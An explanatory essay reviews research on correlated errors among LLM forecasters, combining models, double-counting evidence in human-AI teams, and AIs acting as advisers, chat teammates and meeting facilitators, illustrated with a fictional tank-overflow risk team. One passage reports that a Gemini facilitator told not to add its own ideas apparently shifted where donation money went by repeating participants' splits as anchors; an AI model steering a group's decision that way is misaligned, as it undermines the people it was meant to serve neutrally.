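The figure of 0.77 comes from Theodor Spiro's *The Oracle's Fingerprint*. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions that had been settled on Metaculus between 2019 and 2025. The error correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. The models may have seen some of the answers in training, but leaving out the 27% of questions where this seemed likely raised the average only to 0.78. Spiro concludes that the three models work like a single oracle with some noise, and puts their effective number at about 1.3. However, 1.3 is the formula's limit for an unlimited number of such models, and the formula gives 1.2 for three.

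However, Spiro's error measure makes the correlation hard to interpret. The error is the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose two judges know nothing and answer 50% every time. Both are 0.5 too low when the event happens and 0.5 too high when it doesn't, so their errors are perfectly correlated. This correlation comes only from the shared outcome, but it could be mistaken for a strong shared bias.

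The same thing happens if the judges give different answers. Suppose two people independently pick a random number between 15% and 85% for every question, and half of the events happen. Each person's picks have a variance of about 0.04, and the outcomes have a variance of 0.25. Each person's errors therefore have a variance of 0.29, of which 0.25 is common to both people, so the correlation between their errors is 0.25 / 0.29 = 0.86. That is higher than for the three LLMs, although the two people have no beliefs in common.

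So the correlation of 0.77 overstates how much bias the models share. It does mean that averaging their forecasts would barely improve the Brier score, but this is partly because nobody can fully predict which events will happen. Spiro compares the models with people, whose errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, but takes that range from earlier research instead of measuring it on the same questions. The contrast between 1.2 models and 2.1 people therefore illustrates the formula well but is weak evidence about LLMs.

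Calculating the correlation separately for events that happened and events that didn't partly solves this problem. The random pickers' correlation then falls to zero, as it should. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) recommends the same separation for repeated judgements by one model. Two models that reason before answering seemed to have far more correlated judgements than the others, but the difference disappeared after this separation. The corrected figure would still mix shared mistakes with shared knowledge, because good forecasters all give higher probabilities to the easy cases.

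The correlations in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* and *SynthAVE* don't have this problem, because they depend only on whether each answer was right or wrong. Two judges who tossed coins would make uncorrelated errors by that measure. This evidence is therefore better than Spiro's, though it concerns a different kind of task. The correlations in *RoPoLL* are harder to interpret, because they are between the judges' scores, and good judges would also agree on which texts deserve high scores.

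The correlation between models' errors also doesn't reflect a constant bias that they share. If every model overestimates every probability by ten points, the correlation is the same as it would be without that bias, and averaging the estimates doesn't remove the ten points. All three of Spiro's models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 points on average.

Asking a person as well as an AI doesn't guarantee independent errors either. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found positive correlations between the errors of people and LLMs on ForecastBench, though here too, part of the correlation probably comes from scoring both against the same outcomes.

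### Whether AI errors have spread to forecasters

Spiro also looked for signs that people had adopted the models' errors. For 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, Spiro compared the Metaculus community's forecast from before that month with its first forecast after 1 February 2023. The community had moved slightly towards the LLMs' answers (a correlation of 0.20), but it had also moved towards the actual outcomes. Once Spiro accounted for that, the LLMs' remaining influence was small and not statistically significant.

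This is weak evidence that AI had no effect. If the true effect were as large as the one Spiro measured, a study of this size would have had only a 23% chance of detecting it. Spiro estimates that a reasonable chance would require about 500 questions. ChatGPT was also only about two months old at the second measurement, so few forecasters can have relied on it. The Metaculus forecast is also a type of median, which hardly moves if a minority of forecasters copy an AI.

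A third analysis suggests that the models learned their biases from people. On questions settled before ChatGPT appeared, the Metaculus community and the LLMs overestimated the same kinds of events. On technology questions, for example, both were about 25 points too high. Across five subjects, the correlation between their biases was 0.87. It fell to −0.28 for questions settled after ChatGPT appeared, but with so few subjects, the change could easily be due to chance. The earlier correlation may also be inflated because people and LLMs were scored on the same outcomes. If several technology projects happened to fail, both would look too optimistic.

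If Spiro is right about where the biases come from, asking an LLM is a poor way to check an assumption that most engineers share. An LLM trained on decades of reports that treat operators as reliable may well agree with a team that makes the same assumption.

### Choosing models that add something

Spiro's models are now old. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, June 2026) tested more recent ones on 113 yes-or-no questions from a 2025 Metaculus contest. The researchers gave each model the same background research, then tried all 101 ways to divide five forecasts among five models, with at most three from any one model, to find the best combination.

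The best team had two forecasts from an open model given extra training on forecasting questions, and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. It had none from Kimi K2.5. The table shows how much the score fell when the researchers excluded a model and chose the best team from the remaining models. On this scale, answering 50% every time scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100.

| Model excluded | Points lost |
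|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 1.7 |
| Open model with forecasting training | 0.6 |
| GPT-5 | less than 0.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | less than 0.1 |

Grok 4 was the third most accurate model on its own, but its forecasts differed more from the others'. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro gave such similar forecasts that either could replace the other. Mixing only those two gained at most 0.6 points over the better one, while adding the specially trained model gained about 2.7. Aitchison and colleagues measured diversity by how far the forecasts differed from one another, without subtracting the outcome, which avoids the problem with Spiro's measure.

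The exact figures are uncertain because the researchers chose the best team using the same 113 questions on which they scored it, and they give no margins of error. They also work for Mantic, a company that makes AI forecasts, and newer models have replaced most of those they tested. This evidence is too weak to justify a plant buying access to Grok. A more durable, general point is that the second most accurate model may be a worse addition than a slightly less accurate one that makes different mistakes.

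Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, reached a similar conclusion with 15 models, from small ones that run on a laptop to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models answered 254 questions from the prediction market Manifold without searching the internet. On the 94 questions settled after the end of every model's training data, the plain average of their forecasts had a Brier score of 0.313, worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. A statistical method that learned from earlier questions how much weight to give each model scored 0.241. It tended to give more weight to models with independent errors (a correlation of 0.48), while a model's accuracy made almost no difference to its weight. With only 15 models, even the 0.48 correlation could be due to chance.

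Douven distinguishes independent errors from answers that are spread out. Three models that answer 1%, 5% and 20% disagree, but if all three double their estimates whenever a question mentions fire, they share an error. A team that picks models because their answers look different may therefore get less independence than it expects.

A team can benefit from adding a less accurate model if its errors are independent enough of the first model's. If neither model tends to guess too high or too low, adding the second to a simple average helps as long as its typical error is less than √(r² + 3) − r times that of the first, where r is the correlation between their errors. With r = 0.77, the second model's typical error can be at most 13% larger. With r = 0.2, it can be up to 54% larger. This is a good reason to ask a retired operator about the valve even if an LLM would usually be more accurate.

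*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) gives some guidance for teams that can't measure r themselves. It found that models from the same developer, with the same underlying design or of similar size, were more likely to give the same wrong answer. When two versions of Meta's Llama were both wrong, they gave the same answer 97% of the time. More accurate models also tended to share more errors, so the problem may persist as AI improves. A team that wants a second model should at least choose one from a different developer, but it may gain more by giving the second model different documents.

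### How people respond to a panel of AIs

The effective number describes how useful a panel is if somebody combines its answers sensibly, but people reading the answers may combine them badly. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) tested this in *More Isn't Always Better*, an online experiment with 348 people in Japan. Each person made 50 predictions on one of three questions: whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether somebody on a speed date wanted to meet their partner again. Everyone first answered alone, then read advice from one, three or five AIs, and then gave a final answer.

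The AIs were decision trees, not LLMs. A decision tree is a simple program that sorts cases by a series of questions, such as whether a person is married. Each tree was right on 35 of the 50 cases, and the researchers chose trees that made different predictions. GPT-4o only wrote the explanations. LLMs would probably agree with one another more often than these trees did.

People were right about 64% of the time before they saw any advice. On the income task, average final accuracy was 70.6% with one AI and 73.7% with three. On the dating task, the median rose from 64% to 68%. Each gain is about two more correct answers out of 50. On the reoffending task, the number of AIs made no significant difference. Five AIs were not significantly better than one on any task, though this doesn't show that five are worse than three.

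The next table shows how often people with three AIs switched to the panel majority's answer after first disagreeing with it.

| Panel's advice | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree and are right | 90% | 54% | 59% |
| Two against one, majority right | 46% | 31% | 37% |
| All three agree and are wrong | 79% | 58% | 68% |
| Two against one, majority wrong | 40% | 25% | 35% |

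The third row shows overreliance. When all three AIs agreed on a wrong answer, people who had the correct one gave it up in most cases. On reoffending and dating, they followed a wrong unanimous panel at least as often as a right one, so they evidently couldn't tell when the panel was wrong.

One dissenting AI cut this overreliance roughly in half, but people followed good advice less. Overall, on the income task, they were right in 51% of these disagreements when the panel was split and 57% when it was unanimous. The drops on the other two tasks were similar but not statistically significant. Tsuchiya and Baba didn't control when the trees disagreed, and split panels probably came up more often on hard cases, where it makes sense to trust the majority less. The results therefore can't show what would happen if a team added an AI assigned to dissent.

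When a panel of five AIs unanimously disagreed with people, they switched to the panel's answer in 65% to 88% of cases, depending on the task. When one AI dissented, they switched in 38% to 74% of cases, and the drop was significant for the reoffending and dating tasks but not for income. When the panel split three to two, people switched in only 21% to 30% of cases, and the advice no longer made them more accurate. On the income and reoffending tasks, a split panel also left them less confident than before they saw any advice. The researchers attributed this to confusion, which some participants complained of.

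A simpler explanation for the lack of improvement is that a closely split panel contains little information. If five independent advisers are each right 70% of the time, a unanimous answer is right 98.6% of the time, but a three-to-two majority is right only 70% of the time, the same as a single adviser. People who largely ignored a split panel may therefore have been sensible rather than confused.

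Tsuchiya and Baba also gave some of the three-AI panels human faces, names and a conversational tone. This made no significant difference to accuracy or to how often people followed the advice.

Disagreement is also normal in a good panel. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculated how often independent advisers split with at least two on each side. Among 20 advisers who are each right 90% of the time, this happens in 61% of cases, although the majority is almost never wrong. When the researchers simulated advisers with correlated errors, the panels split less often but were more often unanimous and wrong. Correlated errors therefore make unanimity more common but weaker evidence that the answer is right. If five LLMs that are each right 70% of the time made exactly the same errors, their unanimous answer would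 be right only 70% of the time, compared with 98.6% if their errors were independent.

### Counting the same evidence twice

A team can make a related mistake with only one AI. The process engineer reads the alarm log and puts the odds that the alarm is faulty at three to one. An LLM reads the same log and also answers three to one. If the engineer treats this as new evidence and multiplies the odds, they become nine to one, and the engineer's confidence rises from 75% to 90%, even though both estimates are based on the same log.

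Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) call this correlation neglect in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*. Their example is a doctor who doesn't realize that an AI's recommendation already includes the key test results. The same group developed the idea further in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), which MIT publicized on 30 November 2026 (Zewe, 2026, *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*). The paper describes a person who has to choose between two answers with an AI's help.

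In their model, evidence comes in small pieces called cues. A person or an AI with more cues is more capable and is right more often. Overlap is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. Trust is the weight the person gives to the AI's evidence, where 1 means taking it at face value. If the person and the AI are equally capable, overlap equals the error correlation r, calculated separately for each true answer. An ideal decision-maker would then treat the two as 2 / (1 + r) independent judges, as in the formula for panels.

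A person who ignores overlap completely adds the AI's evidence, multiplied by trust, to their own. The AI then makes the person less accurate if its capability is below this limit:

(trust + 2 × overlap − 2) / trust × the person's capability

With full trust and 90% overlap, an AI makes a person's decisions worse if its capability is below 80% of theirs. With half trust, this limit falls to 60%, so being somewhat suspicious of an AI gives some protection against double-counting. If overlap is 50% or less, even full trust does no harm. In this model, the limit never exceeds the person's own capability, so only a weaker AI can make their decisions worse.

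The possible harm is also small. If a person who is right 76% of the time alone fully trusts the AI and ignores an overlap of 90%, the worst possible AI lowers their accuracy to about 75%. This AI has a little under a third of the person's capability, and a more capable one does less harm. WebWire's copy of MIT's article goes further than the paper in stating that such a team will do worse than either would alone. Under complete correlation neglect, the formulas never put the team's accuracy below both the person's and the AI's.

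For a risk team, the effect on confidence may matter more than the effect on decisions. An AI that exactly repeats a person's evidence can't change their choice between two answers, because it only strengthens the choice they had already made. But a team estimating a probability could report 90% when the evidence supports 75%, and might then cancel an inspection that would have shown that the alarm was fine.

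Kong and colleagues tested their model on data from ChatBench, an earlier experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. They first answered alone and stated their confidence, then saw a response from GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B and answered again. The analysis covers 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 workers.

| AI | AI alone | Worker with AI |
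|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.4% | 85.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.7% | 79.5% |

Workers were right 61.2% of the time alone and 82.4% with an AI. They could have gained more from GPT-4o, because they gave the AIs' evidence only about 29% of the weight it deserved. In a simulation, a rule that followed GPT-4o in 92% of disagreements, instead of the workers' 70%, raised accuracy from 85.1% to 87.7%. A similar rule for Llama was 1.4 points less accurate than the workers, probably because the workers could read Llama's reasoning and spot some of its mistakes.

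The experiment found mostly undertrust. The estimated overlap was 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama, but at the workers' level of trust, double-counting does harm only when overlap exceeds about 0.86. The data also rule out complete correlation neglect, though they don't show how much the workers allowed for overlap. The paper offers a useful theory of when double-counting would matter, but doesn't show that it mattered in this experiment.

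An earlier experiment with radiologists provides more direct evidence. One of its researchers told MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy that the radiologists had treated the AI's reading of a chest X-ray as independent of their own, although both readings were based on the same image. They also gave the AI too little weight overall. When the AI was uncertain, seeing its answer made them less accurate than they were without it.

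Overlap at the plant is probably high whenever a team member pastes a document into an LLM and asks for an opinion. In ChatBench, the workers and the AI both answered from memory, whereas the engineer and the LLM would be reading the same document. A better AI wouldn't necessarily reduce the overlap. In the model, an AI that picks up more cues at random from the same pool has about the same overlap as before, because the person already has the same share of the cues it picks up.

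The manager can reduce double-counting by noting what each estimate is based on and putting estimates with the same basis on one line. If the engineer and three LLMs have all read the alarm log, their four estimates share a line, and their agreement shows only that they probably read the log correctly. The operator's account of the night shift gets its own line, as does an estimate from an LLM that has read ten years of maintenance records nobody on the team has opened. For the valve, estimates from three LLMs that all rely on a manufacturer's figure share one line, and the maintenance planner can add a second by testing whether the valve closes.

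## Discussing the case with an AI in the group

The five team members meet to discuss the overflow, with their separate estimates on one sheet. They can give an AI several roles in that meeting. An adviser gives its answer and leaves the people to discuss it. A teammate writes in the team's chat like a sixth member. A facilitator runs the discussion by asking quiet members what they know and summing up, without giving an answer. The role affects which facts get mentioned and how easily members can disagree. An AI can also argue against the group on purpose, but that raises separate questions.

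### An adviser that settles arguments

Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, found that groups followed an AI more than individuals did, whether the AI was right or wrong. The groups should have had a better chance of catching its mistakes, because any member could object. The study asked 326 people online to predict whether defendants from Florida would commit another crime within two years. 93 people worked alone, and 233 worked in 92 groups of two or three. Each group discussed each case by chat and had to agree on an answer. Before answering, everyone saw the prediction of COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring program that several US states have used.

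| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 60% | 73% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 53% | 68% |
| Rejected the AI when it was right | 37% | 24% |
| Correct answers | 55.3% | 57.8% |

In a pilot, people who hadn't seen COMPAS's predictions agreed with them only 42% of the time, so the high agreement in the table isn't just coincidence. All the differences between individuals and groups are statistically significant except the one in correct answers. COMPAS was right on only 57% of the cases, so the benefit of following its correct predictions more often was nearly cancelled out by the harm of following its incorrect ones more often.

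The same behaviour would help if the AI were better. If it were right 90% of the time and people followed it at the rates in the table, individuals would get about 61% of the answers right and groups about 72%. But the groups were no better than individuals at telling good advice from bad. Groups followed the AI eight percentage points more often when it was right than when it was wrong, compared with ten points for individuals.

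Groups may have relied on the AI more because of how they used its prediction in discussion. In the chat logs, many discussions opened with the prediction, which became the starting point for everyone else. Some members reminded the others of it or cited it to support their own view. Groups also used it as a tiebreaker. In one chat, a person thought that a defendant charged with stealing a car might reoffend, and another disagreed. A third wrote, "Well I guess since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine." The first person then agreed to go along with the others.

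Using an LLM as a tiebreaker ends an argument before anybody finds out why people disagree. Suppose the engineer still thinks the night shift silences the alarm on 2% of deliveries, and the operator gives a much higher figure. If the team accepts the LLM's 5% as a fair compromise, it won't find out that the two disagree because the operator has watched the night shift at work and the engineer hasn't. The manager should ask each of them for their reasons and have somebody read the alarm log. An AI should not settle any question that somebody at the plant could check.

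However, groups didn't follow the AI blindly. When they correctly rejected its advice, they were more confident than individuals who did the same (4.09 against 3.81 on a five-point scale). Chiang and colleagues suspect that a group overrules the AI when one member has a strong opinion, and follows it when members' opinions are weak and conflicting. In one chat, a member pointed out that a defendant had only one earlier offence, committed as a juvenile, and the others quickly agreed. If this is right, it matters a great deal whether the operator speaks up with confidence.

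Groups whose members thought differently from one another relied on the AI less. Each member had earlier judged eight similar defendants alone, which showed how race and the seriousness of the charge affected their predictions. In 13 groups, even the two most similar members were influenced in opposite directions by at least one of these factors. Those groups agreed with the AI 60% of the time, compared with 75% for the other 79 groups, but were no more accurate.

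This is weak evidence for the benefits of diversity. There were few diverse groups, and many of them may have been pairs, because a pair counted as diverse if its two members differed, while in a group of three all the members had to differ from one another. Pairs may follow an AI less simply because they are closer to working alone.

Student groups resisted the AI more in the experiment by Natali and colleagues, at least when they agreed on an answer to a logic puzzle before seeing the AI's. The AI for the puzzles was right more often than COMPAS, so accuracy doesn't explain the difference. The order of work is a likelier explanation, because Chiang's groups saw the prediction before they had said anything. The type of question probably matters too. Students can show each other why the answer to a logic puzzle is right, but nobody can prove that someone will commit another crime. People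 in Chiang's pilot got only 47.5% of the cases right without AI, slightly worse than a coin toss, so most groups had no good argument against the AI's prediction.

A risk team faces both types of question. It can easily check whether the valve has its spare part. Estimating how often a tired driver will pull away with the hose attached is more like predicting a crime. The team will be most tempted to defer to the AI on questions like this, where the AI's mistakes are also hardest to spot.

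### An AI as a sixth member

An AI teammate can also change how people treat one another. In *The Social Cost of an AI Teammate*, published in July 2026, Nia Nixon and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, and the University of Tübingen studied 33 small teams of students that discussed a mountain rescue by text chat. The teams had about 18 minutes to decide whether to send rescuers to a stranded climber as a storm approached. Midway through, they learned that the climber had ignored weather warnings.

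Seventeen teams had three students. The other 16 had two students and an AI, "Clever Lamarr", which ran on Google's small Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite model and had instructions to behave like a fellow student. According to SmarterArticles' *The Loudest Voice in the Room* (2026), the AI talked more than either student in all 16 teams, but its messages contained less new information than theirs.

The students in those teams also responded to each other less. Nixon's team measured how much each person's messages picked up what teammates had written earlier. The average was 0.065 in teams with an AI and 0.098 in teams without one, about a third lower. This gap seems to have existed from the start and didn't grow during the session. Each student also wrote less, although having one fewer person in the team gave them more room to talk. Their messages contained about as much new information as those in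 the all-human teams. They reported less influence over the discussion and a weaker sense of belonging, though the difference in belonging was only borderline significant.

A fact that nobody on a risk team follows up is almost as useless as one that nobody mentions. If the operator writes that the night shift silences the alarm and an AI then posts a tidy paragraph about hose inspections, the discussion may move on to hoses. The operator would have to mention the alarm again in front of the manager, which takes some courage.

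The experiment has a serious flaw, which the researchers acknowledge. A student in a team with an AI had one human teammate, while a student in an all-human team had two. Having fewer human teammates could explain some of the drop, and only a comparison with pairs of students without AI, or with three students plus an AI, could separate this from the effect of the AI. Graffius (2026), in *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"*, adds that the study tested a single talkative AI on newly formed student teams and had no strong measure of how good their decisions were. The teams with an AI may therefore have become less sociable without making worse decisions.

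Students felt less valued in teams where the AI did more of the talking (a correlation of −0.52). With only 16 teams, the true correlation could be anywhere from close to zero to very strong. Causation could also run the other way, because two students who don't get on will leave more of the conversation to the AI.

Longer studies might find something different. *Out of sync* (2026) followed groups that worked with an AI teammate for five weeks. Members rated the AI low on helpfulness, but their views of how well the team worked together improved. The AI may not have caused that improvement, since people who work together for five weeks may well get on better anyway.

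An AI teammate also influences the words people use. In *Collective Attention in Human-AI Teams* (2024), 20 teams of three or four people worked on a puzzle with a voice assistant that gave either helpful or misleading information. The teams adopted the assistant's terms even when they recognized that it was unhelpful and didn't trust it. *AI's Social Forcefield* (2024) adds a second experiment and concludes that an AI's language also affects what people think about and how they relate to one another. If an AI keeps calling the problem "hose integrity", the team may end up discussing hoses without having decided that they matter most.

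The effect on agreement depends on how much of the group is AI. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, had people and LLMs describe the same abstract shape over 40 rounds. In each round, randomly paired participants wrote separate descriptions and then saw each other's. The researchers measured how similar everyone's descriptions had become by the last round.

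| Share of AI in the group | Similarity of final descriptions |
|---|---|
| None | 0.70 |
| 12.5% | 0.75 |
| 33.3% | 0.53 |
| 50% | 0.59 |
| 75% | 0.73 |

A few AIs helped the people agree, mainly by adapting to them. When AIs made up a third or half of the group, people and AIs favored different descriptions. At 75%, the group again agreed strongly, but on the AIs' descriptions. Groups led by people tended to compare the shape to something familiar, such as a sitting rabbit, while groups led by AIs listed triangles and squares. People at first avoided copying partners they thought were AIs, but adopted the AIs' wording as more of the group used it.

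The AIs had an advantage from the start because their first descriptions were much more alike than the people's. Several copies of an LLM in a meeting can therefore look like a majority whose members reached the same view independently. The strength of agreement also didn't show who had led the group to it, since groups that were 12.5% AI and groups that were 75% AI agreed about equally strongly.

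One AI added to the plant's five-person team would make up 17% of the group, which falls between two of Chen's conditions. The result is also hard to apply to the plant, because there is no correct way to describe a shape, whereas an estimate of a tank's chance of overflowing can be right or wrong. But the team has little reason to invite several AIs into the chat, where they may outnumber the people who know the plant.

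In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, by contrast, pairs of professionals with AI wrote proposals that better balanced technical and commercial ideas. They used the AI as a tool, while Nixon's students had to share a chat with an AI that kept adding messages. A team that wants an AI's ideas during a meeting should probably let it answer only when somebody asks.

### Facts that only one person holds

A facilitator can help most when the team faces a hidden profile like the one in the overflow case. The tank overflows if the tanker delivers too much, the alarm fails to warn anyone and the shut-off valve fails to close. Each of the three people in the table knows one troubling fact and assumes that everything else works normally. The figures are invented, and the probability of an overflow is the product of the other three probabilities. The operator has since read the alarm log and corrected the earlier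 guess of 13% to 8%.

| Who makes the estimate | Too much delivered | Alarm silent | Valve stays open | Overflows per delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who knows none of the facts | 1% | 2% | 2% | 1 in 250,000 |
| Engineer (faster pumps) | 3% | 2% | 2% | 1 in 83,000 |
| Operator (silenced alarm) | 1% | 8% | 2% | 1 in 62,500 |
| Maintenance planner (missing part) | 1% | 2% | 100% | 1 in 5,000 |
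| The team, if it combines all three facts | 3% | 8% | 100% | 1 in 417 |

The average of the three people's estimates is about 1 in 13,000, roughly 30 times too low. Averaging can't correct this, because all three estimates are too low, since each person lacks two pieces of bad news. Independent estimates are still a good start, but in this case the team also has to talk about what each person knows.

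Discussion often fails to bring out such facts. People tend to repeat what everybody already knows and to mention facts that support the option they already prefer.

### An AI that draws out facts

Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, tested whether an LLM could help with this. They put 281 groups of five people in a text chat and gave them ten minutes to choose one of three fictional cities for a big sporting event. There were ten facts about each city, worth one point for an advantage, such as friendly residents, and minus one for a drawback, such as high humidity. Eldoron was best with 6 points, against 2 for Myloria and 0 for Cragnio. But the researchers divided the facts so that every member's sheet gave Myloria 3 points and Eldoron only 1 or 2, which meant that members would all have chosen the wrong city if they had voted without talking.

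Some groups had no help, and others saw a written reminder to share what they knew. A third set had an extra participant, not a professional, as facilitator. The rest had GPT-4o as facilitator, which wrote to the group every 90 seconds. Both facilitators had instructions to hear from everyone and keep track of pros and cons, and neither received any facts about the cities.

| Help for the group | Every member shared a fact | Shared facts favoured the best city | Group chose the best city |
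|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 60% | 31% |
| Written reminder | 44% | 48% | 21% |
| Human facilitator | 47% | 47% | 30% |
| GPT-4o facilitator | 61% | 63% | 23% |

GPT-4o clearly improved information sharing. Groups with GPT-4o mentioned about three more of the 30 facts than groups without help, and about 2.5 more than groups with a human facilitator. The gain seems to have come largely from the quietest members. GPT-4o addressed a particular member in 68% of its messages, compared with 25% for human facilitators, perhaps because people find it awkward to single out a silent stranger. Participants rated GPT-4o as better than the human facilitators at drawing out and summarizing information, but also as more distracting. Its messages averaged 79 words, compared with nine for the human facilitators.

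But the decisions didn't improve. The differences in the last column are not statistically significant, and all four figures are below the 33% expected from picking a city at random. A rough calculation from the number of groups suggests that GPT-4o is unlikely to have raised the share of good decisions by more than about seven percentage points.

Alsobay and colleagues suggest that the extra facts may have taken time away from analysis or may not have been the useful ones, or that the members' first preference was too strong. The table supports the last two explanations. The facts that groups shared favoured Eldoron in 63% of the groups with GPT-4o and 60% of those without help, so the extra facts rarely changed whether the evidence favoured Eldoron. Most groups whose facts favoured Eldoron must still have chosen another city. A point for or against Myloria affected their choice nearly twice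 as much as a point for or against Eldoron.

So the groups mostly failed to use the points they had already heard. If they had simply added them up, the share choosing the best city would have risen by between 17 and 40 percentage points, depending on the kind of help. GPT-4o's summaries weren't enough to prevent this, although it had instructions to keep track of pros and cons. A newer model might summarize better, but people could still give most weight to the facts that fit their first impression.

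The plant's team would do better to put each fact straight into a calculation like the one for the overflow. When the planner mentions the missing part, somebody changes the valve's figure from 2% to 100%, and everyone can see the estimate rise from 1 in 250,000 to 1 in 5,000. An LLM could keep the table of figures up to date during the meeting. The table would first need to show that the alarm and the valve protect against the same accident, so the engineer should check its structure beforehand.

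### Summaries that change the outcome

A facilitator that offers no opinions can still influence a decision. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, a Google DeepMind study, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) put 879 participants in groups of three to help divide a real donation of $7,200 among nine charities. In each of three rounds, members divided money among three of the charities on their own, discussed the choice by chat for five minutes, and then divided it again. Groups that agreed more had more say in the final payout, so participants had a reason to seek agreement from the start.

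In the larger of two experiments, each of 225 groups had one round without a facilitator and two with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the facilitator. In one of its two rounds, Gemini summarized the discussion. In the other, it stepped in when it found a problem, such as a silent member or agreement without reasons.

| | No facilitator | Summaries | Looking for problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement before discussion (0 to 100) | 51.8 | 50.4 | 51.1 |
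| Agreement after discussion | 80.7 | 82.2 | 77.5 |
| Messages written by the three people | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Inequality between members (variance in messages) | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |

Neither facilitator significantly changed how much the groups agreed. This may be because there was little room for improvement, since at least half of the discussions without a facilitator ended in perfect agreement. Everyone also had the same information, so there were no hidden facts for an AI to draw out.

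The facilitator that looked for problems provides the closest test here of whether AI can reduce groupthink. It recorded premature or unexplained agreement 636 times, or nearly three times per five-minute discussion, and usually responded by checking whether the members really agreed. Agreement was about three points lower than without a facilitator, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This result doesn't rule out a benefit in a risk meeting, because people choosing between worthy charities may have had no serious doubts to uncover.

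The facilitators did seem to change where the money went. The Global Fund for Women received 5.5 percentage points less when Gemini looked for problems, and 3.8 points less when it summarized, than in discussions without AI. Each charity got a third of a round's money on average, so this is a substantial shift. Gemini had instructions not to introduce its own ideas, but from reading the transcripts, Parisi and colleagues think it often repeated the splits that participants had proposed, including unusual ones, and so turned them into anchors. They treat the finding as exploratory because they hadn't planned the experiment to measure shifts for individual charities.

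The same thing could easily happen at the plant. Suppose the engineer says early on that the tank will overflow once in 200 years, and the LLM repeats the figure in every summary. By the end of the meeting the others have seen it five times, mostly from a source that seems neutral, and the operator may hesitate to argue that overflows are much more likely. A safer summary would list every member's original estimate with the reasons for it, or leave the numbers out until the team has finished sharing facts.

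Participants' opinions of the facilitators did not reliably reflect the facilitators' effects. Most people preferred having one, and many said it made the discussion more inclusive. But the members' shares of the conversation remained about as unequal, and when asked after each round whether they had felt heard, they gave an average of 4.4 out of 5 with a facilitator and 4.5 without. In the smaller experiment, people preferred Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini to Claude 4.5 Haiku, although the first two each wrote more than 500 words in five minutes, about five times as many as the three people combined.

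An AI that makes a discussion more pleasant may also make it easier to give in. In *Exploring AI-Supported Disciplinary Mediation in Student Project Teams' Text-Based Communication* (2026), 12 students tried an AI mediator in a scripted disagreement. They valued it as a neutral presence that softened the argument and made it easier to concede. Making it easier to concede is useful if it helps the engineer accept the operator's account of the night shift gracefully, but harmful if the operator drops the subject to keep the peace. A facilitator instructed to help the group reach consensus has no way to determine which of them should concede.

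The manager could therefore ask the LLM to collect facts and leave the team to reach agreement. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that an AI facilitator could also talk to members privately, which would suit the operator. Before the meeting, the LLM could ask each person what they have seen go wrong with the alarm, the valve and the pumps, and let them check the wording before anyone else sees it. The team would then start with all three facts in the table and could discuss whether the figures are right and whether deliveries should wait until the valve has its part.

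## Using an AI as devil's advocate

Once the team has combined its three facts, the remedy looks obvious. Repairing the shut-off valve would cut its chance of failing back to 2% and make overflows about 50 times rarer, at 1 in 21,000 deliveries. The manager drafts a judgement that the new supplier may start as soon as the valve's part is fitted, and everyone agrees. Janis would have wanted a devil's advocate at this point. Nobody at the plant wants to spend an afternoon attacking a draft their colleagues like, so the manager considers giving the job to an LLM.

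### What human devil's advocates achieve

Researchers were testing devil's advocates long before LLMs existed, often alongside a related method called dialectical inquiry. According to a Macmillan textbook, members using this method object to a proposal and also suggest a rival solution.

*Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) compared the three approaches in groups of middle managers working on strategic plans. Groups that used dialectical inquiry or devil's advocacy made better decisions than consensus groups, and their members re-examined their own assumptions more but were less willing to accept what their group had decided. Practice improved the decisions and the members' reactions, and it shortened the meetings. In *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*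 (Schweiger and Sandberg, 1989), groups using either method also produced better recommendations than the average of their members' individual ones, while the consensus groups did not.

De Dreu and Weingart (2003) cite a 1990 summary by Charles Schwenk, who found that individuals also judged better after hearing a devil's advocate. In a later experiment that is closer to what a risk team needs, Valacich and Schwenk (1995) studied groups that met in person or communicated by computer. Groups with a devil's advocate considered more alternative solutions to a case problem, and chose a better one, than groups that used dialectical inquiry or relied on an expert's view. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro compared 25 groups and found that devil's advocacy led to better assumptions than dialectical inquiry but took longer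 to produce a plan.

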